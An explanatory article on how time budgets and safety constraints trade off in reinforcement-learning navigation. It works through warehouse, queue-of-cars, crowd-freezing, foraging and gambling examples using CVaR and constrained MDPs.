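# Cautious and aggressive reinforcement-learning policies under time limits: speed against safety in navigation with hazards

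## What do a time budget, a safety cost and a risk-aware policy mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Robot navigation is a common test of the method. The robot has to reach a goal within a fixed number of steps, and some places or objects on the way are dangerous to enter or touch. A cautious policy gives up speed to reduce the chance or size of the harm, while an aggressive policy accepts more harm to make faster progress. When the safe way is also the slow way, there may be no policy that does well on both a time limit and a safety limit.

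Research on the conflict between speed and safety comes from safe reinforcement learning, route planning and robotics. These fields use "budget", "risk" and "deadline" for several different quantities, which a small example helps to distinguish.

### One robot, one goal, one hazard, one clock

Suppose a wheeled robot in a warehouse has to reach a charging dock. The direct aisle is 10 metres long, and an oil spill covers 2 metres of it. The route through a dry parallel aisle is 14 metres long. The robot moves 0.1 metres per step, and the run ends after 150 steps, wherever the robot is. The spill is the hazard, and the 150 steps are the time budget, written T.

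OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, defines a policy as "a rule used by an agent to decide what actions to take". In current systems the rule is usually a neural network that turns what the robot observes into a motor command. One policy drives through the spill and another turns into the dry aisle. An episode is one run, which ends when the robot reaches the dock, fails or uses up its time budget. The reward is the score at each step, here 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Because floors, traffic and wheels vary from run to run, designers compare policies by expected return, the average return over many episodes. With this reward, expected return is the share of episodes in which the robot arrives in time.

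The safety cost is a second signal, separate from the reward, that adds 1 for each step the robot spends in the spill. Both aisles give a return of 1, but the direct aisle takes 100 steps and has a safety cost of 20, while the dry aisle takes 140 steps and has a safety cost of 0. If the time budget falls to 120 steps, the dry aisle ends in a time-out, with the robot still 2 metres short and a return of 0. The cost limit, written d, is the largest safety cost per episode that the designer allows.

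A designer could instead subtract a penalty w from the reward for every step in the spill. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, which introduced the Safety Gym suite of simulated robot tasks, argues against this because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe policy, and too severe a penalty may yield an agent that learns nothing. In the warehouse, a small change in w can reverse the best policy. With a 120-step clock, driving through the spill earns 1 − 20w and standing still earns 0, so the best policy drives through every time at w = 0.04 but never leaves the start at w = 0.06.

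### The problem in symbols

The standard alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises reward while its expected safety cost stays within a limit. Ray and colleagues used the following form for their experiments, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it:

maximise over π: E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

subject to: E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

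Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the safety cost at each step, and E is the average over the episodes that π produces.

The E in the second line means that the limit applies to the average safety cost, so single episodes can exceed it. With the 120-step clock again and d = 5, the dry aisle always ends in a time-out, and the direct aisle always has a safety cost of 20, four times the limit. A policy that picks the direct aisle at random in one episode out of four has an expected safety cost of exactly 5, so it meets the limit even though every successful episode exceeds it. Its expected return is 0.25, the highest of any mixture of the two routes within the limit.

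*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports a similar result from a route-planning experiment that limited the probability of a contact. As the limit fell from 0.30 to 0.02, the mean contact rate fell from 0.268 to 0.011 and the travel cost rose from 22.41 to 33.99. At two intermediate limits, the algorithm had a lower travel cost than the best single fixed policy that met the limit (25.49 against 29.35), because no fixed route had a contact rate near 0.15. The algorithm's mean contact rate met the limit there, but individual instances could exceed it.

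Some papers add a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies the signal once for each step of delay. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many tasks state the cost limit as a plain sum over the episode even where the formal problem uses discounted sums, and that the limit must be on the same scale as the quantity it limits. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a plain limit of 25 allows a robot to spend 2.5 per cent of its time in hazards. With γ = 0.99, the weights of all the steps add up to about 100, so the same limit allows the robot to spend a steady 25 per cent of its time there. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) left out the discount for one of their safety constraints, reasoning that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present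 one.

### Three budgets

Safety Gym's baseline experiments contain all three of the quantities that papers call a budget, or treat as one.

| Budget | What it counts | Value in the experiments | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget, T | Steps in one episode | 1,000 | The episode ends |
| Cost limit, d | Average unsafe steps per episode | 25 | The episode goes on, and training adjusts the policy |
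| Training budget | Steps over the whole of training | 10 million for the two simpler robots, 100 million for the four-legged one | Learning stops |

Ten million steps make up 10,000 episodes. A method that "learns faster" needs fewer episodes, but the robot it produces may take just as long to reach the goal.

Tightening a budget can also make behaviour more cautious or more aggressive, depending on what the budget limits. In *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025), it limits the total risk that a team of agents may take. The planner produced conservative routes when this budget was tight and shorter ones as it loosened. A tight time budget instead favours the short path through the hazard.

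### Conditional value at risk

Now let the spill vary in size. Ten episodes in the direct aisle produce these safety costs:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 18, 30

The average is 5. Suppose another policy produces 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, which also averages 5. A CMDP with d = 5 accepts both policies and treats them as equally safe.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them. It is the average over the worst stated fraction of cases. At 20 per cent, that means the worst two episodes of the ten: (18 + 30) / 2 = 24 for the first policy, and 6 for the second. Where the fraction cuts through an outcome, only part of that outcome counts. At 25 per cent the first policy's CVaR takes in the 30, the 18 and half of the 2, which gives 19.6. The general formula, from Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, for a cost X and a worst fraction q, is

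CVaR = (1/q) × (P[X > v] × E[X | X > v] + (q − P[X > v]) × v)

where v is the value at risk, the smallest value that X exceeds with probability q or less. At q = 100 per cent CVaR is the ordinary average, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

Value at risk alone is a weaker guide than CVaR because it does not reflect how bad the worst episodes are. For the first policy at 20 per cent, it is 2, and it would still be 2 if the worst episode cost 300 instead of 30, while CVaR would rise from 24 to 159. A chance constraint has the same weakness. The first policy satisfies a rule that at most 20 per cent of episodes may cost more than 10, however bad those episodes are. Chow and colleagues regard such a rule as most useful when there is a clear failure state, such as a collision, and what matters is whether it happens at all.

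Papers use α differently, which can cause mistakes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the worst 20 per cent as α = 0.2, while the formula of Chow and colleagues uses α = 0.8 for the same thing.

### Averse to what?

A risk-aware policy considers the spread of outcomes as well as their average. A risk-averse policy, in the usual sense, accepts a somewhat worse average outcome in exchange for better outcomes in bad cases. Neither definition determines how fast the robot drives, because neither specifies which outcome the policy considers.

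Suppose that forklifts sometimes block the dry aisle. If we time every episode to completion, even past the time limit, eight in ten take 140 steps, one takes 170 and one takes 190. The average of 148 is within the time budget of 150, but the limit would cut off two episodes in ten. The worst fifth of episodes average 180 steps, whereas the direct aisle always takes 100. Two risk-averse agents can therefore choose different routes. One that minimises the CVaR of safety cost at 20 per cent takes the dry aisle, where it is 0 rather than 24, and one that minimises the CVaR of travel time takes the direct aisle through the spill, where it is 100 rather than 180. Similarly, on a single route, an agent averse to collisions slows down near obstacles, while one averse to time-outs may speed up.

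All of these versions exist in the literature. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applies CVaR to the safety cost. *Return Capping* (2025) applies it to the return, so the bad cases are the episodes with the lowest total reward, which in the warehouse are the time-outs. Meggendorfer's simplest setting gives every step before the goal a cost of 1, so lateness is the only risk. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (Parmentier and Meunier, 2014) treats CVaR and the probability of being late as two risk measures that the same route-planning algorithms can handle.

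Ray and colleagues objected to defining safety by a risk measure on return alone, because such a measure mixes how well the agent does the task with how much harm it causes. In the warehouse, an agent that guards against its worst returns drives through the oil, which supports their objection.

In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026), a simulated robot follows a route while a language model interprets a corridor sign or a delivery request, and the answer may require a different route. The study sets a separate target for each of three losses: close calls in at most 3 per cent of missions, wrong decisions in at most 5 per cent, and late arrivals in at most 10 per cent. Letting the model reason in full cut wrong decisions on corridor signs from 25 per cent to 1 per cent. But on a robot's onboard computer that was also processing camera images, full reasoning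 took so long that late arrivals exceeded their target.

Stopping was not reliably safe either. The robot never hit anyone while moving, but in 23 per cent of the main missions, simulated pedestrians, who never gave way, walked into it after it had stopped. Iqbal counted these contacts separately from close calls. Including them would have made early braking look far less cautious.

A risk-aware policy can favour speed over safety. Meggendorfer proved that once an episode has run past the value at risk, a policy that is optimal for the CVaR of travel time need only minimise the expected number of remaining steps. In his example, the best choice at one junction depends on the time already spent, and late in an episode it is the riskier option, which is slightly quicker on average. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) proves that a risk-aware agent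 may also seek risk outright when it has few resources and little time left.

### A deadline against a price on time

Designers have two quite different ways to make an agent care about time. They can end the episode at step T, or they can make each step of delay a little expensive, through a discount factor or a small penalty per step. *ARGUS* (2025), a route planner for unmanned ground vehicles, offers both. Its "safe-within-time" mode minimises risk among the routes that meet a maximum duration. Its "balanced" mode minimises a weighted sum of travel time and risk, and has no latest arrival time at all. (A third mode finds the fastest route on which no single map cell exceeds a risk limit.)

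For a reward of 1 at the dock, the arrangements value an arrival as follows:

| Arrival at step | Deadline of 150 | Discount factor 0.99 | Penalty of 0.002 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 140 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 151 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Under the deadline, a robot can take up to 150 steps without losing any reward. If it has 40 steps to spare, it can use them all on a detour, but if it takes one more, it loses the whole reward. Under a discount or a penalty, every extra step taken for caution reduces the return, but a late arrival still has value. An experiment that uses only a discount or a penalty therefore cannot show what a policy would do when it is about to run out of time.

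A time limit in the code is a deadline in this sense only if it is part of the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes such limits from those that programmers use to cut episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience. Chow and colleagues use "time-out" for the ordinary stopping point of a training run, which doesn't imply failure. Pardo and colleagues showed the difference on a small grid with one goal worth 50, another worth 20, a penalty of 1 for every move, and a cut-off after three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time and was trained to treat the cut-off as final learned to stay where it was whenever both goals were out of reach. A second agent, trained on equally short episodes but to treat the cut-off as an interruption with more reward to come, learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on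 the grid.

Pardo and colleagues note that researchers often use a discount factor below 1 even in tasks with a fixed end. OpenAI describes a similar practice, in which the algorithm optimises the undiscounted return but uses a discount to estimate how good each state is. Combining a discount with a deadline favours speed more than the deadline requires. With γ = 0.99, an unobstructed trip down the dry aisle is worth a third less than the trip through the spill, although both reach the dock in time.

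## Why does a cautious policy miss deadlines that an aggressive one meets?

A robot's arrival time is the length of its route divided by its speed, plus the time it spends standing still. Caution can lengthen the route, lower the speed or add stops. If a policy rates every available move as too risky, the robot stands still until the time limit. Only some of this delay makes the robot safer.

### Detours and lower speed

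Suppose the oil spill in the warehouse shrinks from 2 metres to 0.8. The shortcut down the direct aisle still takes 100 steps, but its safety cost is now 8. The detour through the dry aisle takes 140 steps at the full speed of 0.1 metres per step and has a safety cost of 0. A more cautious policy takes the same detour at 0.07 metres per step and needs 200 steps.

| Time budget | Shortcut | Detour at full speed | Slow detour | Lowest cost of arriving |
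|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 steps | Time-out | Time-out | Time-out | No route arrives |
| 100 to 139 | Arrives, cost 8 | Time-out | Time-out | 8 |
| 140 to 199 | Arrives, cost 8 | Arrives, cost 0 | Time-out | 0 |
| 200 or more | Arrives, cost 8 | Arrives, cost 0 | Arrives, cost 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the speed-safety frontier, the lowest safety cost achievable at each time budget. The cost is the same for every deadline from 100 to 139 steps, then drops to zero at 140.

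With a budget of 120 steps, an agent can't both arrive in time and stay out of the oil. With 150 steps, it can do both by taking the detour at full speed. The slow detour still times out at 150 steps while the shortcut arrives, so comparing only those two policies would wrongly suggest that speed and safety conflict.

Risk-averse training can lead an agent to choose a longer route. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) reports an experiment in Cliffwalk, a small grid world where the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. An agent trained on the worst 10 per cent of outcomes took the safe path and had a stable cost in testing, while a risk-neutral agent's cost varied widely.

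Lower speed helps because it shortens the distance a robot needs to stop. That distance is

v × r + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, r is the reaction time and b is the braking deceleration. If each step in the warehouse lasts a tenth of a second, full speed is 1 metre per second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot stops in 0.7 metres. On the slow detour it moves at 0.7 metres per second and stops in about 0.39 metres. It has cut its stopping distance by 45 per cent, and the trip takes 43 per cent longer.

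The shorter stopping distance matters only where something could appear less than 0.7 metres ahead. Suppose this could happen only at one blind corner, 2 metres long, and the rest of the dry aisle is clear. A policy that slows down only at the corner takes 149 steps, just within a 150-step time budget. Slowing down everywhere takes 200 steps and gives no extra protection on the clear stretches.

Two cautious agents can also fall behind by different amounts when they face the same danger. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows an episode from a driving game in which each agent follows a car that brakes several times. The risk-neutral agent hit the car. The agent trained with the paper's method kept a safe margin and fell less far behind than an agent trained with another risk-averse method. This is a single episode, so it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

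Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, provide measurements of the delay. They simulated a surface vehicle that had to steer among obstacles and through vortices that its sensors could not detect. Its neural network predicted a range of possible returns for each action, and a setting at deployment determined how much of that range the vehicle considered when it chose. They compared a standard network with one whose training had included many different attitudes to risk. These are the results in their easiest setting, with six obstacles and four vortices:

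| Outcomes considered | Standard network: success | Standard network: time per success | Varied training: success | Varied training: time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.7% | 34.9 s | 96.0% | 34.0 s |
| Worst 75% | 92.0% | 35.4 s | 96.7% | 34.2 s |
| Worst 50% | 54.7% | 68.6 s | 94.7% | 35.0 s |
| Worst 25% | 30.7% | 83.1 s | 8.7% | 145.7 s |

Considering only the worst half of outcomes almost doubled the time of a successful trip with the standard network, but added one second with the other network. The time that a given level of risk aversion adds therefore also depends on how well the network has learned to act at that level.

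The extra time did not make the standard network's vehicle safer. Time-outs never exceeded 1.3 per cent in this setting, and nearly all the failures were collisions, which Zhang and colleagues defined to include leaving the area. They attribute the poor results at 25 per cent to the vehicle ignoring three-quarters of its predictions when it chooses an action. The times cover only successful trips.

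### Waiting for something to move

When a person or a cart blocks an aisle, a robot can wait or turn back. *OSCAR* (Sahak, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for this choice in a simulation in which temporary obstacles blocked about 5 per cent of the route segments. A robot that always waited took 218.2 seconds on average to reach its goal, including 186.2 seconds standing still. A robot that always turned back took 264.7 seconds and changed its route 24 times per trip.

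The researchers' own method learns from experience how long each type of obstacle tends to stay and uses this to calculate how long to wait before turning back. Even a reduced version, with no memory of blockages seen earlier in the trip, took 185.9 seconds. The worst rule treated every blockage as permanent and removed the blocked segment from the map for the rest of the trip. The robot could therefore run out of routes, and it reached the goal within an hour in only 13.1 per cent of trips.

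The calculation behind the waiting time is easy to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the obstacle clears after 5 seconds with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays for a minute. The direct route takes 10 seconds once it is clear, and the detour takes 24. The expected times are:

- turn back at once: 24 seconds
- wait 5 seconds, then turn back if the way is still blocked: 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 29 = 19.2 seconds
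- wait for as long as it takes: 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 70 = 31.5 seconds

Sahak and colleagues set out to minimise average trip time, and a 5-second wait does that, but a deadline can change which choice is best. With 25 seconds left, a robot that turns back at once always arrives on time, while one that waits is late 30 per cent of the time. With 20 seconds left, the detour takes too long, and waiting gives a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time.

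Standing still can also be dangerous, as it was in Iqbal's simulation. *TASC* (2026) reports tests of a rule that stopped a simulated service robot from moving forward whenever the predicted time to a collision fell below a threshold. With a threshold of half a second, the rule prevented only 6 to 15 per cent of collisions. With a threshold of two seconds and ten pedestrians, it raised the collision rate to 30.9 per cent, because people walked into the stopped robot, and the time-out rate to 14.0 per cent. Comparable policies without the rule timed out in fewer than 1.5 per cent of episodes.

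These figures depend on how the simulated pedestrians behaved. They reacted to the robot only when it was within a 200-degree arc in front of them, and they yielded weakly. More considerate pedestrians would make stopping safer, but the robot would still lose time.

### The freezing robot problem

Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, as they may in a dense crowd, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this as the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. People get through similar crowds, so a usable path often exists.

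One cause is that uncertainty about where pedestrians will be grows with time. If a pedestrian's sideways speed could be up to 0.3 metres per second in either direction, the area the robot has to avoid is 0.6 metres wide after one second and 3 metres wide after five. With several pedestrians, these areas overlap and close every gap. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

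Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect prediction would not solve this problem. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk and treats those paths as fixed. Each additional person takes up some of the remaining floor, so the robot's best path must get worse as the crowd grows, and at some density no acceptable path is left. This can happen with very few people. If three colleagues walk abreast down a corridor, the robot finds no way past them, although they would step aside for anyone coming the other way.

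The mistake is to assume that people's paths do not depend on the robot's. Trautman considered two ways to correct it. A planner could assume that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot chooses, but he rejected this because it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous. He chose to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and to predict all the paths together. His model starts with a separate prediction for each person, and then makes any combination of paths less likely if it brings two of them close together at the same moment. For each pair and each moment, it multiplies the probability by

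1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the width of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. (This α has nothing to do with CVaR.) With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h, and 0.99 at a distance of 3h. The most likely combinations are therefore those in which everyone bends a little. If one person doesn't make room, new observations of that person's movement outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes round.

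Trautman tested the idea over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the most developed version of his cooperative planner. At close to one person per square metre, that version performed about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. The separate-prediction planner was built to be careful, but its evasive manoeuvres could be hazardous. In one run, the robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way.

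Trautman's argument concerns planners that predict people's paths and then search for a gap. A learned policy may do neither, but a penalty in its reward can also keep it from moving, as the penalty for oil did in the warehouse. Suppose that arriving is worth 1, standing still is worth 0, and a collision costs C and ends the episode. If the chance of a collision on the way through the crowd is p, then setting off has an expected return of

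(1 − p) − pC

and standing still is better whenever C is larger than (1 − p)/p. With a penalty of 5, the robot sets off through a thin crowd where p is 0.1, for an expected return of 0.4. In a denser crowd where p is 0.2, the expected return is −0.2 and the best policy is to stay put until the time-out. Nobody has changed the penalty, but the robot has stopped moving.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, likewise warn that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. They tested several methods in a simulated arena 3 metres square, with a limit of 100 steps, and counted an episode as a safe success only if the robot reached its goal without touching anyone. One method was ORCA, a rule-based technique in which each agent assumes that the others will do their share of the avoiding. As the number of pedestrians rose from 11 to 21, ORCA's rate of safe success fell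 from 95.2 to 74.8 per cent and it spent more of its time stationary, even though it received the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian. Assuming that others will cooperate is therefore not enough to prevent freezing if the rule for sharing the space is too rigid.

The learned policy's safe success rate in the same study fell only from 96.2 to 86.4 per cent, and the robot was stationary less than 1 per cent of the time. The policy's reward included a penalty for coming close to people, which the researchers reduced as the crowd around the robot grew denser. Without this scaling, the penalties for each neighbour add up and can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Removing the scaling lowered safe success in the densest crowd to 80.4 per cent, but that result had a standard deviation of 7.4 points over five training runs, so the benefit of scaling is less certain than the averages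 suggest.

Freezing remains common in learned systems, according to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026). Some of the remedies it describes identify places where the robot is likely to become trapped, so that the robot can adjust its speed or route before it gets there. Such a robot may accept a short delay early on to avoid a stop of unknown length later.

Whether a slow or hesitant policy counts as a failure depends on the time limit. *HiCrowd* (2026) records a time-out when the robot takes more than three times as long as a straight-line trip would. Under the same rule, the warehouse deadline would be 300 steps, and even the slow detour would count as a success. The study also records the percentage of time steps in which the robot is stationary, which can reveal hesitation in episodes that end before the deadline.

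### The Queue of Cars

The delays described so far come from particular routes, speeds and crowds. Pardo and colleagues devised a simpler problem with only two actions, one slow and safe, the other fast and dangerous. A car is stuck in a queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5, or try to overtake, which moves it forward one slot with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. A crash ends the episode, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

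Pardo and colleagues do not say what happens in the remaining 10 per cent of attempts to overtake, so the figures below assume that the car stays where it is. These figures are calculations from the paper's probabilities, not results reported in the paper.

A car that always takes the safe action reaches the exit within 12 steps if at least nine of them succeed. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences, 299 contain nine or more successes, a probability of 0.073. A car that always overtakes needs nine advances before its first crash. The probability of nine advances in a row is 0.8⁹, or 0.134. Including sequences in which the car stays put up to three times along the way raises the total to 0.338.

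We find the best policy by working backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, the chance of success is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. We use those values to find the better action at each slot with one step left, then repeat the calculation for each earlier step back to the start. The table compares the three policies. For the best policy, we assume that the car stops overtaking once it can no longer reach the exit in time.

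| Steps available | Policy | Reaches the exit | Crashes | Times out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Always safe | 0.073 | 0 | 0.927 |
| 12 | Always dangerous | 0.338 | 0.652 | 0.010 |
| 12 | Best use of both | 0.400 | 0.546 | 0.054 |
| 15 | Always safe | 0.304 | 0 | 0.696 |
| 15 | Always dangerous | 0.346 | 0.654 | under 0.001 |
| 15 | Best use of both | 0.602 | 0.343 | 0.055 |
| 16 | Always safe | 0.402 | 0 | 0.598 |
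| 16 | Always dangerous | 0.346 | 0.654 | under 0.001 |
| 16 | Best use of both | 0.669 | 0.280 | 0.051 |

With 12 steps, the aggressive policy succeeds more than four times as often as the cautious one, but extra time barely helps it. Even with unlimited time, each slot ends in an advance or a crash, with odds of eight to one in favor of advancing, so its chance of getting through nine slots is at most (8/9)⁹, or 0.346. The cautious policy fails only by running out of time, so it is almost certain to arrive if given enough. It overtakes the aggressive policy at 16 steps.

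The best policy does much better than either because it chooses when to take the risk. With 15 steps, it reaches the exit in 60 per cent of episodes, against 35 per cent for the car that always overtakes, and it crashes about half as often.

A simple rule determines the choice. Let A be the chance of eventual success if the car moves forward at this step, and let B be the chance if it stays where it is. Both take into account that one step has gone. The two actions are then worth

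safe: 0.5A + 0.5B

dangerous: 0.8A + 0.1B

The dangerous action is better only when 0.3A is greater than 0.4B. This means that the car's chance of success after staying put for one step (B) must be less than 75 per cent of its chance after advancing (A).

When a car is one slot from the exit with one step left, failing to advance means missing the deadline, so B is 0. Overtaking is then the better choice, with a success rate of 0.8 against 0.5 for the safe action. With two steps left, a car that stays put can still overtake on the last step, so B is 0.8. A is 1, so B exceeds the rule's threshold of 75 per cent of A, and the car should begin with the safe action. Its chance of success is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 if it overtakes at once.

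Repeating the calculation for every slot shows how late the car can leave the switch to danger:

| Slots from the exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most steps left at which danger is best | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |

At the start, nine slots away, the car should overtake if it has 12 steps left and stay in the queue if it has 13. In 13 steps the safe action produces only 6.5 advances on average, so a car that used only that action would probably be late. The safe action is still the better first move, because the car can start overtaking later if the queue doesn't move. With 15 steps, the best policy starts with the safe action and overtakes at the fourth step if the car hasn't moved in the first three.

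A policy whose only input is the car's position cannot follow this rule, because the right action at a given slot depends on the time left. Pardo and colleagues found that a network that also received the remaining time learned to adapt this way, while networks without it learned various worse strategies.

The threshold depends on the probabilities in the problem. If the dangerous action raises the chance of advancing by g and has a crash probability of c, it is the better choice when B/A is less than g / (g + c). Here g is 0.3 and c is 0.1, which gives 75 per cent. If the chance of a crash doubled to 0.2 and the chance of advancing stayed at 0.8, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent, so the car would have to be in more trouble before overtaking made sense.

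The result also depends on the reward, which treats a crash and a time-out as equally bad. Suppose a crash carried an additional penalty of k. If the car were one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking would be worth 0.8 − 0.1k and staying in the queue 0.5. If k were greater than 3, the car should stay in the queue even on that last step, despite a 50% chance of missing the deadline.

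## Does a tight deadline make risk-taking the best choice?

The car in the queue overtakes late in the episode because it earns a reward only if it arrives in time. This kind of objective changes which risks are worth taking. When an agent must cover a certain distance by a certain step, its chance of success depends on how widely the outcomes spread around the average as well as on the average itself, so it is not indifferent between two options with the same average, as an agent that maximises average progress would be.

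### The threshold rule

Suppose a robot has to cover 100 metres before its time runs out. Its progress varies from run to run and follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of spread. If R is the distance it needs, its chance of success is

P(success) = 1 − Φ((R − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The fraction in brackets is the number of standard deviations by which the required distance exceeds the average.

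| Mean progress | Spread | (R − μ) / σ | Chance of covering 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 m | 2 m | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 95 m | 10 m | 0.5 | 31% |
| 105 m | 2 m | −2.5 | 99.4% |
| 105 m | 10 m | −0.5 | 69% |

A robot whose average run would fall short of the goal needs an unusually good run to succeed, and a wider spread of outcomes makes one more likely. If its average run would reach the goal, it should keep the spread small, because only an unusually bad run can make it fail. When the average is too low, a wider spread can be worth having even if it lowers the average further. For example, an option with a mean of 93 metres and a spread of 10 succeeds 24 per cent of the time, about forty times as often as the steady option with a mean of 95.

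*On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) showed that the size of the effect depends on how close the mean is to the threshold. At a mean of 101 metres, an option with a spread of 10 metres succeeds 54 per cent of the time, while one with no spread always succeeds. At a mean of 130 metres, the variable option succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, so the choice hardly matters. The choice also hardly matters at a mean of 70 metres, where both options almost always fail.

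The rule also works only if outcomes spread above the average as well as below it. Hazards often spread them mostly below. Suppose a robot covers 99 metres in 95 per cent of runs and crashes after 19 metres in the rest. Its mean is 95 metres and its standard deviation is about 17, the largest so far, but it never covers 100 metres. A risky option helps a robot that is behind only if it sometimes makes the robot faster.

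Finally, the calculation assumes a single choice for the whole run. If the robot can switch later, it may do better to start safely and delay the risk, as the car in the queue does with 13 steps left.

### Birds at nightfall

The rule appeared earlier in biology. In 1981 Stephens modelled a small bird in winter that needs a certain energy reserve by nightfall to survive until morning. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes his conclusion, the energy-budget rule. If a steady source of food will provide enough, the bird should use it. If not, its only chance is a variable source with the same average yield. The model has the same conditions as the robot example: the reserve at dusk follows a normal distribution, survival is all or nothing, and the bird can control the mean and the spread.

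One experiment in their review let yellow-eyed juncos choose between a feeding station that always had four millet seeds and another that had one or seven with equal probability. The birds preferred the variable station at 1°C, when they needed more energy, and the constant one at 19°C.

The wider evidence for the rule is mixed. Kacelnik and Bateson tabulated 59 studies of animals choosing between constant and variable food sources. When the amount of food varied, the animals were mostly risk-averse and sometimes indifferent, and their preference depended on their energy budget in only some of the studies. When the delay before the food varied, they were always risk-prone, whatever their reserves. Lim and colleagues reply that an animal far from starvation loses almost nothing by choosing the "wrong" option, so natural selection would act only weakly against that choice. They add that the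 negative results tend to come from larger species, for which one day's shortfall is less dangerous. These findings affect how well the rule predicts animal behaviour, but not the arithmetic, which shows only which choice maximises the chance of passing a threshold.

### Bold play

Gambling theory reached a similar result by another route. In the game of red and black, a player wins or loses the amount staked, with probability p of winning each round, and plays until reaching a target or going broke. Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Timid play means staking the minimum every time. Dubins and Savage proved that bold play gives the best chance of reaching the target when the game is unfair. The formulas that Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives for both strategies show how large the difference can be. For a player who has $50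 and wants $100:

| Chance of winning a round | Bold play | Timid play, $1 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 55% | 55% | 99.996% |

This game has no deadline. Bold play is best when the chance of winning each bet is 45 per cent, because every dollar staked loses money on average and a player who makes many small bets stakes far more in total. At 55 per cent, each dollar staked makes money on average, so making many small bets helps the player.

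Large stakes remain the best choice in an unfair game when there is a time limit. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* proves this for a continuous-time version of the game. It shows that if one choice maximises both σ, the spread of the movement, and μ/σ², the drift divided by the variance, the player should make that choice. In an unfair game, large stakes maximise both. In a favourable game, large stakes give the higher σ but small stakes give the higher μ/σ², so the result doesn't determine which is best. Without a deadline, only μ/σ² matters, according to *Continuous-Time Red and Black*, so small stakes are best in a favourable game.

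A robot that moves towards its goal on average resembles a player in a favourable game. With unlimited time, patience gives it the best chance, so any advantage of boldness comes from the clock. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, wrote a program that finds the best stake in a favourable game with a deadline. If f(i, T) is the best chance of success with i dollars and T rounds left, then

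f(i, T) = the largest value, over all allowed stakes x, of (1 − p) × f(i − x, T − 1) + p × f(i + x, T − 1)

The calculation works backwards from the deadline, as it did for the queue of cars. For a player with $100 who needs $200 and wins 60 per cent of rounds, it gives these results:

| Rounds left | Best first stake | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 60% |
| 2 | $100 | 60% |
| 3 | $50 | 64.8% |

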